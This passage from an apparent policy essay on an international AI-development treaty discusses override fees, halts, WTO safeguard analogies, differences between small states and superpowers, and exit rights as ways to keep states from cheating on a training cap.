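States could also repeat halts until they amounted to a permanent override. The Safeguards Agreement deals with a similar danger. In an emergency, a government may raise tariffs before it has finished its inquiry, but only for 200 days, which count towards the four-year limit. If the inquiry finds no injury, the government must refund the extra tariffs. An AI treaty could likewise count each halt towards a yearly limit and charge more for each repeated halt.

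Changing the mandate, for example by raising the training cap, should be slower and harder, because it changes what counts as cheating for everyone. The voting threshold and the length of the enforcer's mandate also add to the difficulty. But slow changes are a problem when the mandate is flawed. If better algorithms have made the cap obsolete, the enforcer can apply it perfectly and still do harm, and repeated three-day halts are a clumsy stopgap until the parties agree on a new cap.

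### When one state can afford it and another cannot

The analysis so far has assumed that an override hurts every party equally. Rosendorff and Milner make the same assumption and study two identical countries. Real treaty members would differ a great deal. A fee that hurts a small state by 20 might hurt a superpower by only 2.

The superpower may also be harder to catch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats sophisticated and well-resourced states as the main threat to such agreements. If the enforcer detects only 40 percent of a superpower's violations, the override fee has to hurt the superpower by 25. The same fee would hurt the small state by 250, more than the malfunction would, so the small state would never override the enforcer, however sure it was of a fault.

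The parties could set the fee in proportion to each state's economy or its stock of AI chips. WTO rules already give developing members easier terms, letting them keep a safeguard for up to two years longer than others and use one again sooner. But a superpower would have to pay more than anyone else for the same right, and it could refuse to sign.

Weak states might settle for the freedom to leave the treaty. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that weak states join organisations dominated by powerful members when they can leave freely, because this insures them against later changes they dislike. Their analysis of organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 supports this. They think such insurance matters most when members can be outvoted.

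In the model, a state that can leave freely has an override cost close to zero. This does little harm if the state has no large data centres, because it has nothing to cheat with. But a superpower could exploit this by building a data centre in a state that can leave freely. And if dangerous training comes to need less computation, as Koopmanschap and Barten think it may, small states will be able to cheat by themselves. The treaty could make it harder for a state to leave as the computing power on its territory grows.

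A superpower that leaves the treaty is hurt mainly by what its rivals can take from it or do in response. If it expects them to resume a dangerous race, its loss from leaving may be far greater than 25. If it thinks it would win that race, the loss may be close to zero, and no penalty written into the treaty would deter it.
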